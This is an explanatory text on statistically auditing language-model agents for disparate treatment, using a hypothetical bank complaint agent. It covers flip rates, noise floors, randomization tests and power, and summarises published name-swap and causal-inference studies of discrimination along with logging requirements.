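Two common measures of such differences come from a study of language models that grade human call-centre workers. Some call centres now use these models to grade recorded conversations, with questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models grade 3,000 real transcripts, then changed details such as the worker's name and had the models grade the transcripts again.

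The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which changing the cue changes the decision. If the complaint agent asks for documents under one name but not the other in 60 of 1,000 pairs, its flip rate is 6%.

The mean absolute score difference does the same for scores by averaging the gap between two versions' scores, regardless of which is higher. If one worker scores 70 under one name and 75 under another, and a second worker scores 80 and 77, the average difference is 4 points.

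Averaged over everything the researchers changed, the share of decisions that flipped ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. A name that signalled a different ethnicity flipped 6.0% of decisions on average, or 9.7% when the worker also used a few words associated with that ethnicity, such as "gracias". Changing how polite the worker sounded flipped 6.9%. Showing the model old coaching notes about the worker had the largest effect, flipping 16.4%.

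### What a flip rate hides

A flip rate counts changes in both directions. Here are two ways in which 60 flips in 1,000 pairs might divide:

| | Even split | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for documents only under the group B name | 30 | 40 |
| Asked for documents only under the group A name | 30 | 20 |
| Flip rate | 6% | 6% |
| Gap in request rates | 0 points | 2 points |

An auditor can distinguish these cases with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that flipped. If the agent asks equally often under both names, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur about 1.3% of the time. A 40 to 20 split is therefore fairly good evidence of a gap, while an even split is no evidence of one.

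A flip rate also mixes the effect of the name with the agent's own randomness. Consider three versions of the complaint agent. Two make a fresh random choice for each complaint, and the third always makes the same choice when it sees the same complaint and name:

| Version of the agent | Gap in request rates | Flip rate between names | Flip rate between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, asks 30% under either name | 0 points | 42% | 42% |
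| Random, asks 20% under A names and 40% under B names | 20 points | 44% | 40% |
| Consistent, asks 20% under A names and 40% under B names | 20 points | 20% | 0% |

(The 40% is the average for the two names. The consistent version asks everyone under a B name whom it would ask under an A name, plus another 20%.)

An auditor who ranked these versions by flip rate would put the consistent one last, although it treats the groups just as differently as the one with the highest rate. Subtracting the flip rate between repeated runs helps, but the result can still look deceptively small. If a random agent asks with probability p under one name and q under the other, then

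flip rate between names − average flip rate between repeated runs = (p − q)².

Suppose an agent makes a request in 20% of runs for one group and 40% for the other. The flip rate, which is how often two independent runs differ, is then 44% between groups and averages 40% within them. The 20-point gap in requests raises the flip rate by only 4 points, so the auditor should report the gap itself.

### The noise floor

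The noise floor is the difference expected between repeated runs of identical input. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues estimated it by having each model grade the original transcripts several times. Claude 4 Sonnet's flip rate was 5.41% when the researchers altered the input and 1.33% when they didn't. DeepSeek-R1's rates were much closer, at 10.88% and 9.00%.

The researchers conclude from such comparisons that the models respond systematically to the changes. This is reasonable, though a model may respond to a change in the text without responding to ethnicity or sex. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a flip rate of 10.57% and a noise floor of zero, but a model can answer the same text identically every time and still change its answer after a trivial edit, as Basu and Chakraborty found when they swapped synonyms.

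The complaint audit therefore needs a second baseline that swaps names within the same group. If replacing Emily with Anne changes as many decisions as replacing Emily with Tamika, those changes are not evidence that the agent responds to race.

### Why six groups differ more than two runs

When an audit compares more than two groups, it is easy to underestimate how far apart their results can be by chance. Suppose the complaint agent scores each complaint's merit from 0 to 100, its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, and names have no effect. Two runs of one complaint will differ by 4.5 points on average. If the auditor runs the complaint under six names, one for each of six groups, the highest and lowest scores will be 10.1 points apart on average, more than twice the difference between two runs, even though the agent is not biased.

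Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft of their paper on AgentFairBench, their name-swapping benchmark. They found a spread about 2.4 times the difference between two runs and interpreted it as substantial disparity. Part of the confusion comes from their use of "mean absolute score difference", a term borrowed from the contact-centre study, for the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores. In the contact-centre study, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues average over pairs of versions, so noise alone would give 4.5 points however many groups they compared.

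The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is x or lower. A value x lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k are at or below x, which has probability F(x)ᵏ, or all k are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding up the remaining probability over every x gives the expected spread:

E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx.

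If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this comes to 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. The ratio is about 2.25 for any σ:

| Number of scores compared | Average spread when σ is 4 points | Multiple of the two-run difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 10.1 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem if the auditor counts a flip whenever the six versions of a complaint don't all get the same decision. If an agent asks a random 10% of customers for documents, its decisions will differ in 18% of pairs of runs and in 47% of sets of six.

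The simplest correction is to divide the spread by 2.25 before comparing it with the two-run difference. Morla and colleagues instead simulate the spread of six scores using the noise in their repeated runs, which avoids assuming a normal distribution. They also estimate the noise separately for each case, because a model may score some cases much more consistently than others, and pooling them makes the noise floor too high.

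In a set of 40 comparisons, the uncorrected method put 32 spreads above the noise floor and the corrected one put 10. Most of those 10 came from a model that gave nearly the same score every time. Its noise floor was close to zero, so even a tiny spread could exceed it.

### Shuffling the labels

A spread can also miss a small difference that always goes the same way. Morla and colleagues look for these with a within-set randomization test, which the complaint auditor could run as follows:

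1. Calculate each group's average score over all the complaints, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
2. Within each complaint, shuffle the group labels among the scores.
3. Calculate the gap again from the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles).

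If names make no difference, the real arrangement of names is no more likely to stand out than any shuffled one, so a low p-value is unlikely. Shuffling names within each complaint also prevents differences in the strength of complaints from looking like favouritism towards a name.

Suppose the auditor scores ten complaints under two names, and the score is exactly 2 points lower under the group B name every time. The labels can be assigned in 1,024 ways, and only two of them make all ten differences go in the same direction. The p-value is therefore about 0.2%, although the 2-point difference is less than half the average gap between two runs in the earlier example.

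The test uses the gap between group averages because that gap changes when the labels are shuffled. It can't use the spread within each complaint, because swapping the labels on two scores doesn't change the scores themselves. The spread would stay at 2 points in all 1,024 arrangements, so every shuffled result would equal the real one and the p-value would always be 1.

### How many complaints to test

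Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Auditors can estimate it by simulation before they collect most of their data:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Measure the agent's noise with a few repeated runs.
3. Generate artificial results with that noise and that difference built in.
4. Run the planned test on them, and record whether it finds the difference.
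5. Repeat thousands of times, then add complaints until the test succeeds often enough, for example 80% of the time.

The simulation should use the same number of repeated runs as the real audit, because averaging several runs reduces the noise. Morla and colleagues initially simulated one run per version when they had collected at least two, and underestimated their power by about half. Their corrected figures assume that one of six groups scores lower than the rest:

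| Cases | Runs of each version | Power if the shift is 0.8σ | Power if the shift is 0.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |
| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |

With noise of 4 points, these shifts are 3.2 and 2 points. The researchers recommend running 36 cases three times each, which gives 97% power to detect the smaller shift. Running 50 cases twice each would work equally well with about the same total number of runs, but the third run per case improves the estimate of the noise.

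The complaint agent's 20-point gap in requests is much easier to detect. If the agent makes a fresh random choice on each run, McNemar's test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap with about 90 complaints, each run once under each name. The 2-point gap from the example with 40 and 20 flips would require about 1,200 complaints for the same chance.

Adding complaints won't help detect a group difference if the agent would decide them the same way for anyone. Claude Haiku, for example, approved 93.8% of the loan applications that Morla and colleagues had written to be borderline, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama 3.1 8B approved 56.0% of the same applications, so it was a better test.

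### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues used these methods on 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 24 candidate profiles for the hiring task, 12 loan applications and 12 medical cases, none of which indicated race or sex. Each appeared under six names, one for each combination of race (Black, Hispanic or white) and sex (male or female). The models gave a yes-or-no decision and a score.

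The researchers also tested five versions of the instructions. Four told the model either to decide directly, to reason step by step first, to imagine a discussion between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it wanted more information. The fifth was as long as the step-by-step instruction but didn't ask for reasoning, to check whether length alone had an effect. Each condition is a single model call with no tool executed, so the results concern decisions an agent might make, not its behaviour over several steps.

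Not every model did every task, which left 34 combinations of model, task and instruction to test. With 34 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance even if names had no effect. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it keeps. Four survived, all in hiring:

| Model | Instruction | Corrected p-value | Spread as a multiple of the six-score noise floor |
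|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Decide directly | 0.003 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decide directly | 0.005 | 0.79 |
| Fable | Imagine a discussion | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| Sonnet | Imagine a discussion | 0.042 | 0.90 |

None of these spreads exceeded the noise floor, so an auditor who looked only at spreads would have missed all four. Conversely, two of Llama's spreads were 1.89 and 2.40 times the noise floor, but the randomization test found no consistent order among the groups for either one. Both floors were unstable because Llama's noise varied so much between cases, and the researchers advise discounting the two results.

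In 11 of the 34 combinations, including Llama's surviving result, the spread was reliably smaller than noise alone should have produced. Names are unlikely to have caused this, since an effect of names would normally widen the spread. The estimated noise floor may be too high in those cases.

#### Size and direction

The four surviving effects were small. The highest and lowest group averages were 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on the 100-point scale, and the standard deviation of the group effects was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise. White men's names had the lowest average in all four.

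When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these rates, 0.774, was the only one among the 34 combinations to fall below the four-fifths threshold. But with 48 decisions per group, the gap amounts to seven decisions.

Two results, both from Haiku in hiring, narrowly missed significance. White men's names scored lowest when Haiku could ask for more information, but Black men's names scored lowest when it reasoned step by step. The second result had the largest gap between group averages in the study, at 4.54 points.

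The researchers wrote half of the hiring profiles later than the rest, which allowed a partial check. White men's names came last overall in both halves. Morla and colleagues give the probability of this happening by chance as 0.028, or 1 in 36, but that would be right only if they had predicted which group would come last. Without a prediction, the chance that the second half would repeat the first half's result is 1 in 6, so the repeat is only weak confirmation. Both halves also used the same five names per group, so those particular names could be responsible for the result.

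No loan or medical result remained statistically significant. With 12 cases and three runs, the test had a good chance of detecting a large effect but only about an even chance of detecting a moderate one. The medical cases are also weaker evidence because a yes-or-no decision was a poor fit for triage. A clinician who reviewed them objected that triage puts patients in order of priority and does not turn anyone away.

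#### Requests for information

The closest parallel to the complaint agent's document requests is how often the models asked for more information. In hiring, Haiku did so 16.7% of the time for Black women's names, 13.3% for Black men's, 10.0% for white men's and 8.3% for each of the other three groups. These differences are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.78). Llama asked for more information on 42% to 50% of hiring calls and showed no group difference in the randomization test either.

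The test found no evidence that these models ask some candidates for more than others, but it is too small to settle the question. Haiku made 60 decisions per group, with ten requests in the group with the highest rate and five in the group with the lowest. An earlier version of the paper reported a near-significant result (p = 0.063), which disappeared when the researchers fixed a software error that had discarded most of the repeated runs.

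#### Checking that the test can find bias

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Morla and colleagues therefore ran their software on two artificial models. One took 25 points off every score for a Black woman's name, and the software detected the difference. The other ignored names, and the software correctly reported a difference of zero. But the 25-point penalty is about ten times the largest surviving effect, so this check mainly guards against broken software. The power simulations better indicate whether the test would detect a small bias.

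### One complaint in 36 writing styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, November 2026) comes closer to the invented bank. Priest took real complaints from the CFPB's public database and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of neighbourhood, two levels of education and three levels of income and social status. Priest instructed the models to keep every fact and change only how the complaint was written.

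Three systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other correction or nothing. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each picked one outcome, while the third system, Jev, gave a probability for each. Priest fixed the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once on 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier analysis. With two rewrites of each complaint in each style, the test covered 72,000 texts.

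#### Group gaps

Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly better outcomes. Neighbourhood had no detectable effect. The largest gap in the rate of monetary awards was GPT-4o-mini's education gap of 0.47 percentage points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83). Its gap by social status reached 0.84 points when Priest added the 2,000 complaints from the earlier analysis.

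These gaps matter more than they seem to because monetary awards were rare. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases, and the less educated styles got about 5% fewer awards than the others. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini were both told that only about 3% of complaints deserve money, so the gaps might differ under another prompt.

GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and status were linked mainly to vocabulary, grammar and politeness. Like a response to dialect, these gaps are closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment, though disparate impact applies only to groups that the law protects.

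#### Differences for individuals

Priest defines arbitrariness as instability in an individual decision under changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording, reordering the options or running the system again. One measure is how often two styles of the same complaint get different decisions about money:

| System | Two styles disagree | At least one of the 36 styles disagrees with the rest |
|---|---|---|
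| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

(Jev's figures depend on the cut-off for paying, which Priest set to match the number of awards made by each of the other two systems.)

The values in the right-hand column are larger for the same reason that six scores tend to cover a wider range than two. Auditors who quote one of these values should state how many versions they compared.

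The middle column can understate how unstable the awards were, because most complaints got no money in any style. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases. Half of its 3.8%, or 1.9%, consists of pairs in which the first version got money and the second didn't. A complaint that got money in one style therefore had about a 22% chance (1.9/8.6) of getting none in another.

Little of this variation had to do with age, education or status. Priest had two independent rewrites of each complaint in every style, so it was possible to estimate where the variation in Jev's probability of a monetary award came from:

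| Source | Share of the variation within a complaint |
|---|---|
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| The particular rewrite | 39% |
| Order of the options and random noise | 12% |
| Style effects that appeared with both rewriting models | 1.6% |

Some of the 39% could be effects of style that appeared with only one of the rewriting models. Even so, results differed nearly as much between two rewrites in the same style as between two rewrites in different styles.

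#### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

If a rewrite drops a date or softens an accusation, a different decision may be justified. Priest had two other models compare a sample of rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for a change that could affect the decision and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, but they seldom flagged the same ones. Removing every rewrite that either model flagged, or that changed a dollar amount, lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in that sample only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Altered facts therefore don't seem to explain most of the instability, although the two models may have missed some.

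#### Positive controls

A positive control is a change that should alter the decision. It guards against mistaking a system that ignores its input for one that is fair. Priest edited 200 complaints to add a documented error by the bank that cost the customer money, or to make the problem the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary awards was 91.5 percentage points higher when the bank was at fault than when the customer was.

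On the three-level outcome scale, the effect of these edits was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. These ratios show that all three systems responded to the facts. They are a poor way to compare the systems, though, because a style gap close to zero can make a ratio huge. The edits were also blunt, so they don't show whether the systems would respond to subtler evidence.

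The complaint auditor could use a similar control by adding a bank statement that proves the charge was wrong. If the agent asked for documents just as often, its equal treatment of two names would be very weak evidence of fairness.

### Reporting arbitrariness separately

Group gaps can be small even when individual decisions are unstable, because a gap is a net figure. If 30 customers lose a refund when their complaints are reworded and 30 others gain one, the group averages don't change, but 60 people get a different result. Priest's systems had gaps of under half a point, but their decisions were inconsistent several times as often. Priest cautions that this doesn't establish which is the greater harm, since the two figures measure different things.

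Group differences and random variation also give customers different grounds to object. A customer has a case for disparate treatment if the agent asks her for documents because of her name. She may not have one if the request results from random variation and customers in the other group face the same odds, but she can still object that the bank has no good reason to treat her differently from someone with the same complaint. Priest cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that this kind of arbitrariness matters morally in itself when one system makes decisions on a large scale.

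An auditor should measure both group differences and random variation on the decisions people receive. Jev's probabilities changed more smoothly than the other systems' one-word answers, but this did not clearly lead to steadier decisions. When Priest turned the probabilities into awards at the same overall rate as GPT-4o-mini, two styles of the same complaint got different decisions 3.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could be due to chance.

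For the complaint agent, a full report would give the gap in requests with its margin of error, the number of flips in each direction, and the flip rates for repeated runs and for neutral rewording. A single combined figure could hide a change that makes the agent more consistent but widens the gap between groups. Suppose the bank tries to make its random agent more consistent by running each request decision three times and taking the majority result. The average flip rate between repeated runs falls from 40% to 32%. But the request rate falls from 20% to 10.4% for group A and from 40% to 35.2% for group B, so the gap grows from 20 points to almost 25.

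## Estimating disparate treatment from deployment records

Matched sets and replay both need a working copy of the agent. A regulator or an expert witness may have only last year's records of the complaints, what the agent did with them and how they ended. The names on those complaints weren't randomly assigned, so a difference between groups could come from the agent or from the complaints.

### Equal refund rates after unequal selection

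Suppose the bank changes its process so that the complaint agent decides only which complaints go to review, and a separate reviewer, a person or a second model, decides on refunds. Customers whose complaints are not sent to review get no refund. Each group has 100 customers, half with strong evidence and half with weak.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cases sent to review | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
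| Weak cases sent to review | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Refund rate for strong cases at review | 90% | 70% |
| Refund rate for weak cases at review | 30% | No cases |
| Refunds among reviewed cases | 52.5 of 75, or 70% | 35 of 50, or 70% |
| Refunds among all customers | 52.5% | 35% |

(The half refund is an average over many batches of 100.)

Both stages disadvantage group B. The agent drops all of group B's weak cases, and the reviewer is harsher on its strong cases than on the other group's. But the review records alone show a 70% refund rate in each group, because the agent sends on only group B's strong cases, and their higher average strength exactly offsets the reviewer's harshness.

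### The timing of events

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) shows what records like these can establish. In its main example, a police officer arrests someone and writes a report, which a prosecutor reads before deciding whether to press charges. The researcher has data only on people the police arrested.

Other researchers had warned about this kind of selection. If officers arrest people partly because of their race, discrimination has already affected who appears in the records. Restricting a study to those people could then bias the estimate, a problem known as post-treatment bias.

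Gaebler and colleagues reply that the officer perceives race before the arrest, while the prosecutor perceives it afterward, on reading the report. A study of the prosecutor can therefore treat the arrest as part of the background, like the person's criminal record. A hypothetical experiment could change the race stated in the report after the arrest and check whether the charging decision changes.

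The quantity this experiment would measure is the second-stage sample average treatment effect. In the bank's case, let M = 1 if a complaint reached review. Let Y(a) be 1 if the reviewer would refund the charge on seeing a group A name and 0 otherwise, and define Y(b) in the same way for a group B name. Then

effect at review = E[Y(a) − Y(b) | M = 1].

This is the direct effect of the name on the refund decision, averaged over the complaints that reached review. Gaebler and colleagues link it closely to disparate treatment, because it compares how one decision-maker would handle the same file under two apparent identities. The direct effect excludes any harm the agent did before the refund decision.

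The framework is harder to apply when one person makes both decisions. An officer who stops a driver and then uses force has already seen the driver, so it is hard to imagine changing the driver's perceived race between the stop and the use of force. The change is easier to make with a language model, because an auditor can change the name in its input between steps, as in the crossed design.

### The two assumptions

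The first assumption, subset ignorability, concerns what the records contain. Let Z be the group the reviewer perceives and X the facts on record. Among reviewed complaints with the same X, Z must be unrelated to how the reviewer would decide under either name:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1.

In practice, the records have to include nearly everything that influenced the reviewer and that differs between the groups.

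Those facts also have to date from before the review. Suppose the reviewer rates the evidence after deciding each case, and marks every refused case as weak and every refunded case as strong. Adjusting for the rating would then make the 20-point gap disappear, because both groups would have the same refund rate within each rating.

The second assumption, overlap, is that every kind of case that reached review includes people from both groups. The analyst can check this assumption in the data, unlike the first.

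If both hold, the calculation is simple:

1. Sort the reviewed complaints into sets with the same recorded facts.
2. In each set, subtract group B's refund rate from group A's.
3. Average the differences, weighting each set by its share of all reviewed complaints.

Neither assumption requires the first decision to be fair. Gaebler and colleagues showed this by simulating arrests and charges under 25 combinations of police and prosecutor bias, with 10,000 datasets for each. When the data included everything the prosecutor had used, the estimates were accurate no matter how biased the arrests were.

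The police reports in the simulation were also biased, and the adjustment treated them as accurate. If the complaint agent's summaries made group B's evidence sound weaker than it was, a reviewer who relied on them could pass this test while group B customers still lost refunds. The agent would be at fault, and detecting this would require the customers' original documents.

### What adjusting for evidence recovers

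Among strong cases, the reviewer refunds 90% of group A and 70% of group B, so adjusting for case strength reveals a 20-point gap that was not visible in the overall rates. With only 50 cases in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. Ten times as many cases would narrow it to about 15 to 25.

Weak cases are a different matter because the reviewer never saw one from group B. Overlap fails, and the data can't reveal how the reviewer would have treated such a customer. The analyst can report the 20 points as the effect for strong cases only, or calculate the range of possible effects for all 125 reviewed cases. If the reviewer would refund x% of the 25 weak cases under group B names, the average effect in percentage points is

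[100 × 20 + 25 × (30 − x)] / 125.

This is 22 points if x is 0 and 2 points if x is 100, so the reviewer is harsher on average under group B names whatever the missing figure is.

A standard regression with one term for group and one for evidence would hide this uncertainty. Fitted to these records, it would give a 20-point gap for everyone. That estimate depends on the assumption that the reviewer would refund 10% of weak cases under group B names, and the records contain no observations to support that figure.

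The bank also can't tell from the review records what the agent did before review. For that, it needs a log of all 200 complaints and their evidence. The same calculation then shows no gap between the groups in how often the agent forwards strong cases and a 50-point gap for weak ones, or 25 points on average. The total effect on refunds is 52.5 − 35 = 17.5 points. If the bank corrected only the reviewer, group B would get 45 refunds per hundred complaints, still 7.5 fewer than group A.

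Even a complete complaint log only covers what happens after a certain point. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the choice of starting point is partly arbitrary, because the total effect measured from one point is a later-stage effect if the analysis starts earlier. Some customers may have abandoned the bank's complaint form before sending it, and all of these figures would omit them.

### When nobody logged the evidence

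Without a record of evidence strength, the analyst sees only two equal rates of 70%. More data would only make the estimated difference of zero look more certain. In the simulation, analyses that left out the police report underestimated the prosecutor's bias. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 1% to 30% of the time, compared with 94% to 96% for analyses that included the report.

The error can also make an even-handed reviewer appear to favour group B. If the reviewer refunded 90% of strong cases and 30% of weak ones in both groups, group A's overall rate would still be 70%, but group B's would rise to 90%.

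Sensitivity analysis estimates how influential a missing factor would have to be to overturn a result. Gaebler and colleagues applied it to felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of white arrestees. After adjustment for the alleged offence, criminal history, location and other details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 higher. The rate for men was 6 points higher than for women before adjustment and 2.5 points higher after it.

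Prosecutors also had information that was missing from the data, such as forensic evidence. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers used the recorded factors as a guide. A missing factor as informative as criminal history could not have reversed either result, but one as informative as the alleged offence could have reversed the result for race. In the most extreme case they considered, with a missing factor as informative as everything on record except the offence, the race effect could have exceeded 13 points.

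They conclude that perceived race and sex had limited effects on charging in that county, which is reasonable given how detailed the files were. The bank couldn't draw a similar conclusion if it had never logged evidence strength, which is probably the main thing a refund decision should depend on.

A group can also be treated equally at one stage and still bear a heavy burden. Among 1,637 drug possession cases in the same data, prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at nearly identical rates. But 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues treat this as a question of disparate impact.

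### Histories that occur in only one group

Real histories fall into many more kinds than "strong" and "weak". Ten yes-or-no facts about a complaint can combine in 1,024 ways, so a bank with 5,000 complaints would have about five of each kind on average, and many kinds would come from only one group. An agent can also create histories found in only one group, for example by asking only group B for passports.

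To check for this, Gaebler and colleagues predicted each person's group from the rest of the file. A near-certain prediction means the case has few or no counterparts in the other group. This was rarely a problem in the charging data, but an agent's full conversation could reveal the customer's group much more often.

Merging similar histories produces more matches but requires stronger assumptions. For example, an analyst who puts all document requests in one category assumes that a passport request and a bank statement request have the same effect on refunds. In the review example, merging strong and weak cases would satisfy overlap perfectly but bring back the misleading gap of zero.

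Another way to avoid the problem is to ask only about the group that may have been disadvantaged. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, define direct discrimination as the expected change in that group's decisions if the decision-maker believed they belonged to the other group and everything else stayed the same. All of group B's reviewed cases are strong, and group A has strong cases for comparison, so the answer is 90 − 70 = 20 points, without filling in any missing outcomes. We still can't estimate how group A's reviewed customers would have fared under group B names, because group B has no reviewed weak cases to compare with group A's.

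The method starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the paper's loan example, race can affect a decision directly, or indirectly through the applicant's postcode or income. The analyst decides which of these routes are acceptable. In this example, lower income is a fair reason to refuse a loan, but postcode is not.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the direct effect can always be calculated if the diagram is correct, though in practice the records must also contain the necessary comparisons. Some indirect effects cannot be calculated even from complete records. Suppose group B has newer accounts, and account age affects both whether the agent asks for documents and, separately, whether it gives a refund. The analyst wants to count the harm that account age does through document requests, but not its direct effect on refunds. This would require a customer whose account is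 new when the agent decides whether to ask for documents but old when it decides whether to give a refund, and no record contains such a customer.

### Missing and inferred group labels

A bank's records may not include customers' race or sex, and the right substitute depends on whether the study measures disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment depends on the identity the agent perceived, so a label based on the name it saw may be better than the customer's own answer. For example, an agent that responds to names could treat a Black customer called Emily Walsh as white. A measure of disparate impact should still count her as Black.

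Guessing customers' groups from their names usually makes the measured gap smaller than the actual one. The original complaint agent asks 20% of group A and 40% of group B for documents. If the groups are equal in size, the guesses are right 80% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated to the agent's decisions, the request rates would be 24% for customers labelled A and 36% for those labelled B, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

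If the agent itself responds to names, mistakes in inferring customers' groups from their names are probably related to how the agent treats them. Suppose half of group B have distinctive names and receive requests 60% of the time, while the other half have ambiguous names and receive them 20% of the time, like group A. An analyst who dropped ambiguous names would find a gap of 40 points, which is correct for customers with distinctive names, but the gap for group B as a whole is 20 points.

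Gaebler and colleagues also had to infer labels. The county's records appeared to list both Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people as "white", so the researchers used surnames to identify Hispanic arrestees.

Language models can also assign labels, but they may decline to. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines models that infer race and gender from names, and the bias from "informative refusal", which occurs when the people a model leaves unlabelled are not a random sample. The wording of the request can also matter. The researchers tried four versions on 200 names per task, including one that asked for "ethnic or cultural background" and allowed the answer "Uncertain". An auditor should settle the wording before looking at the agent's decisions, and report how the agent treated customers without a label.

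Surveying customers can introduce a similar bias. Suppose the bank sends a survey after each case closes, and 60% of customers who got a refund reply but only 30% of those who didn't. With the original agent's refund rates of 82% and 74%, the rates among customers who reply would be about 90% and 85%. The gap would appear to be 5 points instead of 8.

### Replaying real prompts with swapped names

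If the agent is still running, an auditor can combine the two approaches by re-running real complaints from the log under different names. The cases are realistic because customers wrote them, and the evidence is the same in every version, even if nobody has rated its strength.

In the review example, suppose the reviewer is a model and the auditor re-runs all 125 reviewed files under both kinds of name. This would measure the reviewer's refund rate for weak cases under group B names, which the records lacked. If that rate is 10%, the overall refund rates will be 78% under group A names and 58% under group B names. Re-running all 200 original complaints through the first agent would also show the unequal selection, since 75% would go to review under group A names and 50% under group B names.

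OpenAI applied the same idea to its chatbot in 2024. It re-ran real chat requests with different user names, and a language model checked whether differences between the responses reflected harmful stereotypes. Human raters' judgments supported the model's. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the study covered six models, 66 tasks, two genders, and four races and ethnicities. The company acknowledged that not all users tell ChatGPT their name, that other information probably affects its responses, and that the study relied mainly on English conversations and common US names.

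A successor appears in OpenAI's safety reports for two of its 2026 models, *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.6*. It uses a fixed set of more than 600 prompts. The user opens with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", the model replies with a standard greeting, and the user then asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-4o rates how much the responses to male and female names differ in harmful stereotypes. On this test, GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

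The newer test is easier to repeat across models, but it is further from deployment records. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. It considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by 10 to estimate the difference in normal use. This assumes that the ratio is the same for every model. A new model could do well on the prompts that GPT-4o-mini handled badly and still show bias elsewhere. The reported comparison also covers only male and female names.

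Both versions grade text, so the bank would have to adapt them to count document requests and refunds. The bank should also put the name where its own software does, such as in the account record, rather than in a greeting. Swapping names tests only one kind of cue, and Tonneau and colleagues found that other cues can give different results.

As with edited histories, other signs of identity in a real message may contradict the new name. A replay also tests the current agent, which may differ from the one that produced the log. Before swapping any names, the auditor should re-run a sample with the original names and compare the agent's actions with the logged ones. If they differ by more than the agent's usual randomness, the model has changed or the log is missing part of the agent's input.

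If the replayed agent makes a request that isn't in the log, following the case to a refund requires a simulated customer.

### What the log must contain

The bank has to decide what to log before anyone suspects a problem, because most of these fields are impossible to reconstruct later.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every complaint received, including those the agent or a filter turned away | The analyst can't measure selection before review |
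| A case number that links all the stages, with the time of each event | The analyst can't tell which facts came before a decision |
| The exact input at each decision: instructions, messages, tool results, files and any memory the software added | Unlogged evidence can hide a gap or create one, and replay is impossible |
| The customer's original documents, separate from the agent's summary | A biased summary looks like a fact about the customer |
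| The name and other identity cues in that input, and where they appeared | The analyst doesn't know what identity the agent could perceive |
| The model version, its settings, and who or what made the decision | Results from different decision-makers get mixed together |
| The action taken, the actions available and the amount paid | A lack of options looks like a choice, and unequal amounts look equal |
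| How the case ended, including customers who gave up | The analyst misses the cost of requests |
| The group label, its source, its probability if inferred, and the reason if missing | Labelling errors and non-response look like treatment by the agent |

The group label belongs in a separate file that the agent can't read. If the bank stored it in the account record, the agent would see the customer's race the next time it looked up the account.

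## Testing whether a correction removes the disparity

Once an audit has found a gap, the bank's developers might try to close it by telling the complaint agent to ignore customers' names, having it reason before it decides, or hiding the names from it. They can make all three corrections with a rented model, but not the changes to internal activations that Karvonen and Marks made.

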